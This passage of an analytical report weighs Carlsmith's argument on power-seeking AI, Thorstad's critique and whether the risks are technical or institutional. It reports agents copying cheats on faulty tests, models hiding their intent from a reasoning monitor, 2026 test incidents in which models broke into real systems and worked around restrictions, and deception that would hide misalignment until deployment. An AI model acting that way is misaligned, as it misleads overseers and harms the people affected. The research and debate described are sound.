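These difficulties suggest that some systems will have objectives their designers did not want, but that alone does not threaten humanity. Carlsmith describes a system that runs an electrical grid and, in certain storms, sends power to only one of two towns. The system is misaligned and may do serious harm, but it isn't power-seeking unless it also does something like hacking into other computers to improve its calculations, or resisting attempts to take it off the grid.

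Carlsmith links bad objectives to power-seeking through instrumental convergence, the hypothesis that capable planners will tend to seek power because it helps with so many objectives. He expects that a system planning strategically in pursuit of a bad objective will, by default, seek power in unintended ways on at least some inputs.

Thorstad replies that this conflates claims of very different strength. Power might help agents achieve many of their goals, so many agents might pursue some of it. Predicting human disempowerment requires the much stronger claim, which he calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, that many agents are likely to pursue power to a degree that would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity if they succeeded. Thorstad says that money would help with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness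 and other people's welfare.

He accepts that AI systems will be misaligned to some degree. Even a system that valued people drinking green tea slightly too much would count as misaligned. Disaster requires a system that gives little weight to the harm of disempowering humans, or that values something else enough to outweigh it. He thinks the known cases fall far short of this, and many involve very simple systems, such as a game-playing agent that was supposed to open chests but hoarded keys. He also asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine that it was superintelligent and had the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It said it would not, and gave moral reasons.

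Some researchers have tried to prove that AI agents will seek power. Thorstad concentrates on a 2021 result by Alexander Turner and colleagues, who define the power of a state s as

Power(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

R(s) is the reward for being in state s, and V*(s) is the total reward an agent can collect from there if it acts as well as possible. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count relative to earlier ones. E averages over the rewards the agent might turn out to have. Turner and colleagues prove that, under most ways of shuffling rewards among states, a state with more options has at least as much power as one with fewer. It follows that keeping options open tends to be the best policy.

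Suppose, for example, that an agent can either shut down permanently or enter a room with two spots, either of which it can occupy for as long as it likes. There are six ways to assign rewards of 1, 2 and 3 to these three outcomes. A patient agent chooses the outcome with a reward of 3, which is shutdown in two of the six assignments and a spot in the room in the other four. Most such agents therefore avoid shutdown, because two of the three outcomes keep them running.

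Thorstad uses the same counting to reach the opposite conclusion. He replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can move among but never leave. If Dreamland had 98 states and the room still had two spots, the highest reward would be in Dreamland in 98% of the orders. By this reasoning, designers could make most agents harmless by offering them Dreamland. If that seems too easy, it is presumably because a sophisticated agent would see that the sheep-counting states are much alike. But in that case, the number of states is not a good guide to what agents will do. Thorstad adds that an agent acts on the rewards it has, not on shuffled versions of them, and that avoiding shutdown is very different from wanting to disempower humanity.

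I find this persuasive as a criticism of the theorem, but less so of Carlsmith, whose 2021 text best answers the informal part. He expects advanced systems to understand what humans want, since understanding people is part of being capable. The difficulty is making a system pursue those aims for their own sake. If developers trained an agent to collect bananas in a world full of people, it might learn exactly what people mean by good behaviour, and behave well whenever this earned it bananas. GPT-4o's answer shows that the model understands why giving people tumours is wrong, but the answer is much weaker evidence of what a more capable system would do given a task and the means to carry it out.

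Carlsmith responds to the comparison with humans by arguing that much of their restraint comes from their circumstances. Few people try to start a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a cheque for a billion dollars. This answers only part of the objection, because the person in Thorstad's example could rob a bank without being caught and still refuses. Carlsmith also argues that a misaligned system's planning would have to be restricted in a very particular way for it to see that power would help and yet never act on that, which seems to him "a delicate dance". He concedes that training will select against any power-seeking that developers can observe, and that this might be enough. He lists this step among the places where his concepts are most likely to mislead.

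Thorstad shows that nobody has established Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. Carlsmith's estimate of 40% for the alignment premise doesn't imply that anybody has, since it makes the premise more likely false than true. That premise also requires only unintended power-seeking, on any scale. The later premises about high-impact failures and disempowerment add the catastrophic scale, so readers who agree with Thorstad should probably lower their probabilities for those as well.

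None of this depends on who owns the AI. Carlsmith mentions a version of the objection that might suggest otherwise, in which humans seek power because of their culture or economic system, so AI without the same history need not. He replies that the case for instrumental convergence rests on the usefulness of power, not on human behaviour. Computing capacity would be as useful to a system working for a planning ministry as to one working for a bank.

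### Agents that copy cheating

Thorstad's complaint about simple systems applies less to recent evidence on imperfect proxies. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents from six advanced models. The agents worked on programming problems that each included a faulty test, which no correct program could pass. Their instructions forbade cheating on the tests. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or report the fault.

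When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of one another's work, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those who had seen only honest work. The cheating rate of GPT-4.1, an older model, rose from 9% to 86% after a single accepted cheat. Even when an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 34% of the agents who saw those cheats still cheated.

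These agents broke the rule against cheating after reading it, which supports Carlsmith's distinction between understanding an aim and pursuing it. But they were trying to pass a test, and nothing in the experiments involved gaining power. Vaid used only programming tasks and planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. In networks of 256 agents, cheating spread between neighbours on the first problem, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second.

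In a similar case, researchers at Google DeepMind set 100 agents to work on 71 mathematical conjectures. One agent found a way to exploit the grader, and the trick spread in 27 minutes, according to Constantin's *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them* (2026). In all, 14% of the agents cheated although they had been told not to, and a quarter of the group reported the cheating.

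There is also evidence of the adversarial behaviour that Carlsmith feared. As Vaid recounts, Baker and colleagues reported in 2025 that a monitor that read a model's written reasoning could detect cheating. When they used the monitor in training, so that models lost reward for getting caught, heavily trained models kept cheating and wrote reasoning that hid their intention.

The tendency to cheat is technical, because a ministry that gave the same models the same faulty test should expect the same cheating. How often it appears depends on the organisation. Vaid found that a warning from one honest agent cut the number of cheats from 61 in 80 to 12, and a second warning cut it to 2. Any employer, public or private, could arrange for such warnings. The choice of model also matters. Claude Opus 5.5, made by Anthropic, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat,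 and Vaid suggests that differences in alignment training may be part of the reason. In another study that Vaid cites, however, an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI one, so the ranking may depend on the set-up. If training does explain the Opus 5.5 result, developers in the same market can already differ a great deal, and some of the institutional risk could fall without a change of economic system.

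### Attractive to whom?

All of Vaid's agents used released models. A company that tested one of them alone would have seen it cheat 7% of the time and might reasonably have thought it good enough to use. Carlsmith's phrase "superficially attractive to deploy" describes this sort of situation, and what people find attractive depends on their standards.

If every developer tested models in teams, many flawed models would stop looking attractive, and building a flawed model that passed would take more work. Aligned systems would be no easier to build, but the gap in difficulty that the premise describes would shrink. How much a test can reveal is a technical question, but developers and their customers decide which tests to run and which failures to tolerate.

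Carlsmith's two figures for alignment difficulty, 40% with strong incentives assumed and 35% without that assumption, give a hint of the size of this effect. With an 80% chance of strong incentives, they fit together only if

0.35 = (0.80 × 0.40) + (0.20 × x)

which makes x, the probability of alignment difficulty without strong incentives, 15%. Carlsmith doesn't do this calculation, and it will not bear much weight. He rounds to the nearest five points, and rounding alone would allow x to be anything from zero to nearly 40%. His "incentives" also include technical facts about which methods are cheapest. Still, a fall from 40% to something like 15% would be large enough to make the alignment premise mixed.

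Several participants in the MTAIR workshop wanted to divide this premise into the likelihood that someone builds misaligned APS systems and the difficulty of creating aligned ones. This division suits the economic question because the difficulty is mostly technical, while the likelihood also depends on how many developers there are and how careful they are. The participants did not propose probabilities, but in an invented example, someone might give 50% to aligned systems being very hard to create and, if they are, 80% to somebody building misaligned ones that look attractive. The product is 40%, which matches Carlsmith's estimate for the premise. If more careful institutions halved the 80%, the estimate would fall to 20% even if nobody had learned anything new about alignment.

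They also noticed that the premise could be true in very different worlds. Alignment might be so hard that every APS system is misaligned, or a few conscientious projects might align their systems while reckless competitors do not. In the second case, the aligned systems would be available to help defend against the misaligned ones.

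## The premises about deployment, correction and loss of control

The first three premises could be true without anyone coming to harm. Carlsmith points out that if engineers could not build planes that reliably stayed in the air, people would mostly stop flying, and he thinks similar caution might limit the use of flawed AI. A house-cleaning robot that killed pets, for example, would make little money. His fourth and fifth premises therefore depend on whether people deploy dangerous systems anyway, and whether they can stop the damage from spreading. The sixth is about how bad it would be if they could not.

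### The decision to deploy

Carlsmith uses "deployment" to mean the point at which a system leaves the laboratory and starts to influence the world, even if only through people who follow its instructions. He imagines decision-makers at a company or in a government who have a finished APS system that would seek power once in use. They can deploy it, test it further, retrain it or scrap it. Their choice depends on how likely they think the system is to be misaligned, and on what they expect to gain or lose in either case.

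Decision-makers may misjudge the likelihood of failure because they haven't looked hard for problems or because their tests are weak. The system may also face situations in use that it never faced in testing, or it may have deceived them. Their judgment also depends on how much experience the field has had with such failures and on how well they weigh evidence in general.

Carlsmith lists seven attractions of deploying an AI system, and only profit is clearly specific to markets. Scientists at a ministry could be just as eager for prestige, or as caught up in the momentum of discovery, as scientists at a company. A government might also want a system that cures diseases or gives it power over other countries. The other two attractions are a perceived need to keep up with a competitor and a wish to stop somebody else from deploying first, which can arise between armies as well as between companies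 selling to the same customers.

Some of the gains do not require the system to be aligned, because a company could earn a lot from it before it misbehaved. The company might also expect to contain the misbehavior when it occurred.

Markets also give companies reasons to hold back. Customers may avoid an unsafe product, and its maker may face lawsuits, fines and a ruined reputation. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX aircraft cost about $20 billion directly, and tens of billions more in cancelled orders. Drug companies compete to be first to market, yet he sees no race to the bottom on safety among them, possibly because market forces, regulation and liability prevent one. Decision-makers would have other reasons for caution in any economy, because they and their families could suffer in a large enough disaster, and they may care about everyone else.

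Carlsmith presents this model as a diagram, and notes that real decision-makers need not calculate the expected costs and benefits. One way of writing it as a formula, which is not his, is that they deploy if

(1 − p) × G + p × (g − L) > A

where p is the probability they give to the system being misaligned, G is their gain if it is aligned, g is their gain if it is misaligned, L is the loss they would suffer themselves when it failed, and A is the value of the best alternative, such as waiting.

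Suppose a company would gain $10 billion from an aligned system, would gain $2 billion from a misaligned one but lose $20 billion when it failed, and would neither gain nor lose by waiting. It would deploy if it thought the chance of misalignment was below about 36%. If the failure did $1 trillion of damage and the company had to pay for all of it, the limit would be about 1%. If the company had to cover only its own $20 billion loss, but waiting would lose it $5 billion of business to a rival, the limit would be about 54%. These figures are invented, but they show how much a company's interests can differ from society's even when no one is mistaken about the technology.

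The technical reasons mainly affect p. A system that deceived its testers would lower p and leave the rest of the formula unchanged. Liability affects L, and a rival affects A.

### Deploying without knowing

Carlsmith worries about systems that do well in testing, since he does not expect people to deploy ones that obviously misbehave and so are of no use. He compares the systems that worry him to genetically engineered chimpanzees, cleverer than humans, that design vaccines and military strategies in return for food and entertainment. The chimps do not care about helping humans, and would seize power if that would bring them more food. But in a pandemic, people would be under strong pressure to ask them for a vaccine, and each new use would give the chimps more contact with the world and more opportunities to seize power.

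Testing could mislead developers in two ways. First, a system with long-term aims might behave well until deployment because it understands that deployment would give it more influence. Developers would be watching for this and would probably catch crude attempts first, but Carlsmith compares that to spotting children's lies, which is much easier than spotting those of an adult cleverer than you. He is unsure how common such deception would be, since the system would have to care about being deployed and also escape detection. Second, a system might behave well in every test without any deception, because nothing in the tests gave it a reason to seek power, and then encounter such a reason in use.

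Both reasons are mostly technical. A public laboratory with no deadline could test for longer, but it could not foresee every situation, and a system that can fool a company's testers could probably fool the laboratory's too.

Several incidents in 2026 had both technical and institutional causes. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute had deliberately left internet access on, as was its standard practice at the time. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four more cases, all in tests built by one outside partner.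 Claude's instructions said that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the tests were misconfigured and Claude broke into real systems. OpenAI also disclosed that summer that its models had reached real systems during testing, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames a failure of operational security and two alignment problems, which it calls motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. The alignment problems are technical by the test, and the security failure is institutional. But the security failure does not seem specific to markets, because a public institute and a private contractor both left a model connected to the internet, one on purpose and the other by mistake.

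Harmful actions are partly excusable if the model took its environment to be a simulation. But when Anthropic altered one of the records to make it clearer that the systems were real, Mythos 5 still took offensive actions, while acknowledging that real harm was more likely. The models in the four cases did, however, keep to their assigned exercises, and they never tried to conceal their actions. These cases are therefore evidence that capable models will do harm in pursuit of a task and that the people testing them make mistakes, but not that models engage in the sustained deception that would make a dangerous system look safe enough to deploy.

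### Deploying anyway

People might also deploy a system they know could be dangerous. Carlsmith can imagine a time when nearly all reasonably cautious developers know that existing systems tend to seek power in some realistic circumstances, and people use them anyway. Some would risk even their own lives, as people have done for glory, national strength and scientific discovery. More often, each developer would be taking a small risk of harm that would fall mainly on others. Carlsmith compares this to carbon emissions, which harm everyone a little, while each emitter bears almost none of the harm.

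Small risks add up when many developers take them. If 20 developers each ran an independent 5% risk of a major failure, the chance of at least one failure would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. This example is not Carlsmith's, and he notes that the risks may not be independent. For instance, if one developer finds these systems easy to align, the others may too. The number of developers is an institutional matter, but 20 government laboratories would create the same problem as 20 companies.

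Competition can also make each developer less careful, as in the race between two teams that Critch and Krueger describe. Carlsmith thinks one developer's risk-taking may push its rivals to take more risks, but he warns against relying on formal models of such races, which leave out much of politics and society.

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks. In the first version, the company had committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The new version dropped that commitment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a collective action problem. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers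 with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The company said this had not yet happened but was likely enough to prepare for.

When it announced the change, Anthropic (2026) gave three further reasons, which come out differently under the test:

- It often could not tell whether a model had passed one of its danger thresholds. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, for example, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. This is mainly a technical reason.
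- Governments had turned towards competitiveness and economic growth, and had been slow to act on safety. This reason is institutional, although a planned economy might put growth first too.
- One company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards alone. Anthropic cited a report by RAND, a research organisation, which judged the highest standard of security for AI models currently impossible and thought that reaching it would probably require help from the national security community. The difficulty is partly technical, but a state laboratory might get that help more easily.

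Outsiders put more weight on competition. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive told *TIME* that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". *The Wall Street Journal* attributed the change to competitive pressure. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the blogger thezvi, called that explanation oversimplified but not wrong, and reported that many people who follow Anthropic closely think the company broke its commitments.

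In an appendix to the new policy, Anthropic explains how its behaviour would depend on its rivals. If it had a highly capable model, or was about to have one, and had clear evidence that no competitor would soon catch up, it would delay until it could make a strong case that catastrophic risk was contained. It would also delay if all its close competitors could make such a case and it could not yet. It makes no comparable promise for when a close competitor is careless.

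This resembles the second step of the test, since the technology is the same in each scenario and only the rivals differ. It suggests that at least one developer would be more careful without rivals. But a promise is weaker evidence than behaviour, and the promise to delay while in the lead lapses once Anthropic no longer believes its lead is significant. Anthropic also revises the policy often, and had issued three more versions by the end of May, according to its published list. Its rivals are mostly companies, so the reason is largely system-specific in this case, although a state laboratory that feared another country's laboratory could write the same appendix.

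Competition also spread some of the safeguards. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within a few months of the first one in 2023. California, New York and the European Union later began to require companies to publish such frameworks.

The premise about high-impact failures is partly technical and partly institutional, though it is the most institutional of the six. Carlsmith supports his 65% mainly with institutional reasons, namely the number of developers, their varying levels of caution and the poor prospects for international coordination. His reasons for doubt are that people will probably have learned from smaller failures and that they have strong incentives to avoid a trillion-dollar mistake. He also gives one technical reason for doubt, which is that the misaligned systems may have limited abilities or short-term aims.

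### The alignment tax

The alignment tax is what developers give up by choosing a safer method. It links the technical reasons to the institutional ones, because its size determines how much it matters how institutions behave.

If a safe method adds four months to a system's development, a developer six months ahead of its rivals can use the method and stay in front, but a developer two months ahead cannot. If researchers cut the delay to one month, both developers could use the method and stay in front, even with competition as intense as before. If nothing could cut the delay below ten years, even a laboratory without rivals might be unwilling to wait. Competition therefore matters most when the delay is too long for a developer under pressure but short enough for one that has time. Nobody knows whether the delay for APS systems will fall in that range.

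Anthropic's experience with other safeguards fits this pattern. In May 2025 it activated protections intended mainly to stop people using its models to make chemical and biological weapons, and it says it was able to do this alone at a reasonable cost. It doubts that it could do the same with the safeguards that more capable models may need. Its new policy also promises a significant effort to match any competitor's better safeguard, if this would cost Anthropic no more than it cost the competitor. These measures mostly address misuse and theft, so their cost is not strictly an alignment tax. But they suggest that a company under competitive pressure will pay for inexpensive safeguards on its own and will want its rivals to pay for expensive ones too.

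The tax still matters after deployment, so it affects the disempowerment premise as well as the one about high-impact failures. People who used aligned AI to defend themselves against misaligned AI would still be subject to the tax, so their systems might be weaker or slower than the ones they were fighting. Carlsmith thinks this would put cautious people at a disadvantage unless they coordinated closely. If governments required every developer to use safe methods, no developer would lose ground to a less careful rival by using them, even though the tax would be as large as before.

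### From damage to disempowerment

If misaligned systems caused a trillion dollars of damage, Carlsmith thinks there is a 40% chance that they would go on to disempower humanity.

Some obstacles are technical. An APS system may be poor at some important tasks, and beating the best individuals is easier than beating a large organisation with its own AI. To become more capable, a system might need laboratories, a lot of computing power or human helpers, and some of these are hard to acquire in secret. A factory for advanced computer chips, for example, costs billions of dollars. But copies of an AI system might coordinate much better than humans, and a patient system could behave well for years after deployment, until some other disaster made the risk worth taking.

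How much an AI system could seize depends partly on institutions, because people decide which factories, power grids and weapons to automate. They might automate them because of market pressure to cut costs or because they want to win wars.

The speed of AI progress matters because people need time to respond. Carlsmith thinks a sudden leap in capabilities would make a response harder. At the rate METR reported in November, time horizons would grow about a hundredfold in two years. A law that took two years to pass would apply to systems very different from the ones that prompted it. The pace depends partly on technical factors, but also on how much money people spend and whether anyone chooses to slow down.

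### Whether people would heed the warnings

The institutional part of the premise concerns whether people would respond well enough. Carlsmith uses the term "warning shots" for smaller failures that may alert people before a much larger one, such as early systems lying, breaking out of closed environments or gaining unauthorised access to resources. He expects a good number of warning shots, since weaker systems are worse at judging what they can get away with.

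He gives two technical reasons and one institutional reason why the warnings may not be enough. First, people may see a problem and still be unable to solve it. If developers penalise a system for lying, for example, they may teach it to avoid only the lies they can detect. Second, warnings may become rarer as systems get better at predicting what humans will notice, so that the problem seems to have gone away. The institutional reason is that some people may understand the warnings and carry on anyway for profit, power or some short-term benefit to society. He again uses climate change as his example. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to form a consensus about the problem in the 1980s, yet it was still getting worse when he wrote.

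The incidents of 2026 were mild warning shots, and they give some evidence of how institutions respond. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described more incidents, in which Claude had exploited a software flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website and worked around restrictions on data and on its own tools. Some involved websites run by US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and the actions much less severe than the earlier break-ins.

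On the same day, the White House AI task force announced that all AI companies must immediately report incidents involving their models and repair the harm, according to *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026). The administration's approach had until then been voluntary, at least in name. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) describes the order as a rare effort to exert more power over the companies. The task force did not explain how it would enforce the order or what the penalties would be. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reports that lawmakers had already attacked the administration's strategy as "ad-hoc" in August.

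Anthropic cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026), and the UK institute no longer turns on internet access by default in its cyber tests.

People responded quickly once they knew what had happened, but finding out took months. One of Anthropic's models submitted a visa application to the State Department in May and 19 more in August, and Curi and colleagues report that the company discovered the incidents only in late September. One of the four break-ins happened in January. An earlier search of about 141,000 records missed it, and Anthropic found it in August. The company then scanned roughly 481 million records for similar cases. The models in the break-ins had not tried to hide anything, and a system that did try could take much longer to catch.

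None of this shows how people would behave after a real disaster. The task force asked companies to report and repair, which costs them far less than giving up a profitable system. Carlsmith thinks a frightening enough failure could lead to responses that now seem out of the question, such as a global ban on certain automated systems. But the disempowerment premise assumes that misaligned systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage. In a world where that had happened, people would probably have already failed to act on smaller warnings, so their institutions might be worse than average at responding.

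Carlsmith also gives examples of people holding back from technologies they might have been expected to pursue. Accidents contributed to a large reduction in the use of nuclear power in countries such as the United States, and he thinks the reduction may have done more harm than good. He says that in 1950 he would have predicted more proliferation and use of nuclear weapons than the world had seen by 2021. People have also avoided cloning humans, mainly for ethical reasons. These examples show that people do not always adopt a useful technology, but cloning is a weak comparison to APS systems because a country that gives it up loses little wealth or power. Nuclear power is a closer comparison, but electricity companies could burn coal or gas instead, while a developer that gave up APS systems might have nothing comparable to sell.

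The examples come from more than one economic system. A market economy cut back on nuclear power, and nuclear restraint has depended on both communist and capitalist states. The disempowerment premise is also mixed, because the technical and institutional reasons for it seem about equally important. Even clumsy institutions would have several chances to respond if AI capabilities rose slowly, but good institutions might have none if capabilities rose quickly.

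### Why the last premise is a value judgement

Carlsmith gives a 95% probability that permanently disempowering humanity would be an existential catastrophe, and says he has not thought about this premise very much. The premise is not institutional. It assumes humans have already lost control, and how bad that is does not depend on whether a company or a ministry built the systems.

It might still be technical if the answer depended on what the AI systems were like. Carlsmith mentions several grounds for optimism of this kind. The systems might be conscious and enjoy their lives, or share some human values. They might also pursue good aims simply because they were intelligent enough to recognise them. He finds this last idea unconvincing, and observes that an AI trained to lose at chess would not start trying to win, or to reduce poverty, as it became more intelligent.

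Such facts could change someone's mind, but only together with a judgement about what makes a future good. Someone who knew that the systems would be conscious and content would still have to decide whether that made up for what humans had lost.

The definition of existential catastrophe raises a similar difficulty. If humanity's potential means the best future still possible, humanity might keep all of its potential in a world run by AI systems, because the systems could always decide to create a wonderful future. Carlsmith replies that a future can be possible in this sense and still be extremely unlikely, just as he could jump out of a window but won't. A reader's probability for the premise therefore depends partly on how much weight they give to what the systems could do versus what they probably would do.

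The premise is mostly a value judgement, and is neither technical nor institutional. Its classification matters very little for Carlsmith's estimate, because raising the premise's probability from 95% to 100% would increase the total only from 5.1% to 5.4%. The classification would matter more to a reader who was optimistic about a future run by AI.

### The six premises sorted

Carlsmith gives most of the reasons in the table, but the verdicts in the third column are not his.

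| Premise | Main reasons | Kind | What is uncertain in the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | AI capabilities are growing quickly, and developers can afford the computation | Almost purely technical now, but mixed in 2021 | Whether states could agree on a lasting worldwide ban |
| Incentives | Planning and strategic awareness are useful, and the cheapest techniques may produce them anyway | Technical, if people want to automate powerful work | Whether the people running another economy would want this as much |
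| Alignment difficulty | Developers reward imperfect proxies, do not understand their systems and have little room for error; what they find attractive to deploy depends on their standards | Mixed, mostly technical | How far stricter standards would lower the probability, since Carlsmith's rounded figures give only a hint |
| High-impact failures | Tests miss problems, many developers can take the risk, rivals add pressure and most of the cost falls on others | Mixed, leaning institutional | Whether developers would mostly be deceived or mostly be reckless, and how high the alignment tax is |
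| Disempowerment | The outcome depends on the systems' abilities and the speed of progress, and on how well people respond to warnings and coordinate | Mixed, fairly evenly | How people would respond to a disaster much larger than any AI has caused so far |
| Catastrophe | Humans would lose their say over the future to systems they did not choose to empower | Neither, mostly a value judgement | How much depends on what the systems would do with their power, which is a technical question |

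## Whether another economic system would change the institutional premises

Some of the reasons for the deployment and disempowerment premises would weaken if companies no longer competed for customers and investors. Whether the risk would also fall depends on what replaced the companies. State laboratories might be more careful because they had no sales to lose, or just as reckless because another country's laboratories were close behind. Published arguments on this question usually discuss capitalism as a whole, so the judgments below about particular reasons are this report's own.

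### The argument over Lovely's article

In *Can Humanity Survive AI?*, a cover story for the socialist magazine *Jacobin*, the journalist Garrison Lovely (2024) ties the danger to the economic forces behind AI. He describes companies that race to make AI as powerful as they can without a workable plan for understanding it, and that cut corners on safety to win market share. Their goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), often defined as a system at least as good as humans at almost any intellectual task. An employer with such a system could pay for computation instead of wages. Lovely also expects a dangerous system to be hard to switch off, perhaps harder than the New York Stock Exchange, because by then it would probably be the most valuable thing in existence.

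The incentive to save on wages depends partly on the economic system. A planning ministry might also want to free workers for other jobs, but its officials would not keep the money saved. An AI system would be hard to switch off in any economy that had come to depend on it.

Lovely makes a weaker and a stronger claim about capitalism. He titles one part of the article "Capitalism Makes It Worse", which implies only that the economic system adds to a danger that might exist anyway. Elsewhere he sums up the conflict as "capitalism versus humanity". When he posted the article on the Effective Altruism Forum, Erich Grunewald objected to the stronger claim. Grunewald agreed that competition under capitalism speeds up AI development and so makes safety harder, but he doubted that another system would do much better. He cited the Soviet Union, which built nuclear and biological weapons and in 1980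 spent a larger share of its GDP on research and development than the United States, Japan or Germany did. He added that the Chinese state sets many of its AI industry's priorities and provides some of the investment.

Another commenter gave a reason to expect a larger difference. AI progress depends on accumulating computing hardware, and private owners have a strong motive to accumulate it because they receive the returns. A central planner could decide to spend 20% of GDP on computers, but the officials who made the decision would gain little more from it than anyone else. The person who replied, presumably Grunewald again because the reply defends his original objection, agreed that capitalism probably advances AI faster, but still thought the difference too small to make the economic system a very useful way of looking at existential risk, let alone the main one.

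They were mostly arguing about speed, which has little effect on whether APS systems become feasible by 2070. Speed matters more for the later premises, because if dangerous systems arrive ten years later, people have ten more years to work out how to align them. But a country that slowed down would gain those years only if its rivals did too.

Lovely, who posts on the forum as Garrison, replied that the philosopher David Chalmers had made a similar point in an interview for the article. Chalmers thought that socialist societies would also feel strong pressure to build AGI. Lovely did not dispute this, and said he had tried to describe the world as it is without claiming much about a very different one. But he found it interesting that the leading laboratories were all corporations. He argued that a company can greatly increase its profits by automating work, whereas a government has to balance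 growth and military advantage against stability and popular support, which AGI might damage. He also thought governments were more likely to pay to reduce a risk that companies would pass on to everyone else.

Chalmers and Lovely could both be right. Both kinds of society could face strong pressure to build AGI, as Carlsmith's incentives premise requires, but a government under that pressure might still be slower to deploy a system it did not trust.

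The answer also depends on which alternative people have in mind. In another discussion on the forum, Lovely wrote that almost no socialists he knows want a Soviet-style command economy. His examples of alternatives included worker cooperatives, public banks and seats for workers on company boards. This makes the Soviet record less relevant, but changing who owns the laboratories would not by itself end the competition between them. Cooperatives that sold AI to the same customers would still be rivals, and one that fell behind would lose its income.

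His later book, *Obsolete*, is mostly about a different danger, the replacement of human workers. According to Jacobin's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026), he treats this as a problem of political economy, driven by a small group of people backed by very rich organisations. Systems that did exactly what their owners wanted could replace workers, so this danger is not part of the risk that Carlsmith estimates.

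In *Separating AI's Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) class a model's tendency to mix up facts as a technological problem, and the question of who pays for its electricity as a problem of incentives under capitalism. In their main example, the same AI assistant could give a doctor more time with each patient, or the managers of the practice could use it to give that doctor five times as many patients and dismiss four colleagues.

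Their sorting is less strict than the test used here. They list flattery by chatbots as a technological problem, but they attribute it to developers' choice to train models that please users. That explanation is institutional, and it is system-specific to the extent that developers make this choice to keep customers. The problems they classify under capitalism concern how people share the costs and benefits of AI, not whether AI systems might seize power. Their classifications therefore do not show how a change of economic system would affect Carlsmith's 5% estimate.

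### Costs that fall on other people

Nikhil Venkatesh argues more generally in *Capitalism and the Very Long Term* (*Moral Philosophy and Politics*, 2025) that anyone who cares about people's long-term welfare has reason to want less capitalism, and perhaps to want an economy in which it no longer predominates. He defines capitalism as an economic structure in which private owners, or people acting for them, make most decisions about production, subject to market competition. An economy can be more or less capitalist by this definition.

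His first argument concerns harm that companies cause but do not bear. He imagines that Alphabet, Google's parent company, has a technology that is slightly useful but makes human extinction significantly more likely. The company has some reason to hold back, because its shareholders would prefer to survive, but it loses nothing from the deaths of everyone else. Other people would not pay it enough to stop, because each of them would benefit from its restraint whether or not they had paid. Future people cannot pay at all, and Venkatesh cites a conservative estimate that there will be about ten thousand of them for every person now alive.

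Second, he argues that investors care too little about the distant future. They compare every project with what they could earn by lending the money, and long-term US government debt has paid about 1.7% a year above inflation on average. An investor who discounts at that rate prefers $20 today to $100 in a century. Managers may discount even more steeply, since they might retire before a long project pays off.

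The argument about discounting adds little to an estimate that stops at 2070. At a discount rate of 1.7% a year, someone deciding in 2026 would count a loss in 2031 at about 92% of its size and a loss in 2070 at slightly less than half, which is still a strong reason for caution if the loss is enormous. The losses that a company never counts because they fall on strangers matter much more. Managers who expected to leave within two years might ignore the danger altogether, but so might officials whose superiors judged them on a five-year plan.

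Venkatesh also explains why well-meaning executives might not help. If Alphabet's chief executive refused to deploy the technology, investors would move their money to less scrupulous companies and the board would replace her. Her successor might care just as much about the future, but would expect a rival to deploy something similar anyway. The threat from investors is specific to markets, but a general could just as easily reason that somebody else will deploy the technology regardless.

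He expects owners to resist the remedies too. They tend to prefer lower taxes and less regulation than the average voter, and they can lobby, fund campaigns or move their money elsewhere. He concedes that governments have often regulated companies against the owners' wishes, but usually because voters, unions or social movements pushed them to, and future people cannot vote or go on strike.

Venkatesh's evidence that a different economic system could do better is that governments already provide things that markets neglect, such as schools and asteroid detection. He also thinks altruism has more influence in elections than in markets, because some people vote partly for the good of others, while a company that puts anything above profit risks losing out to one that doesn't. He admits that elected politicians answer only to living voters. He is more confident that economies should become less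 capitalist, perhaps only through new taxes and regulations, than that another system should replace capitalism.

Venkatesh compares owners with society as a whole, but each state that might build APS systems answers for only part of the world. A Chinese government that gave equal weight to all its citizens and none to foreigners would consider about 17% of the world's people, and a US government that did the same would consider about 4%. Both populations far outnumber a company's shareholders, so public ownership would probably reduce the harm that decision-makers ignore, though most of humanity would still have no say.

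### A race between teams

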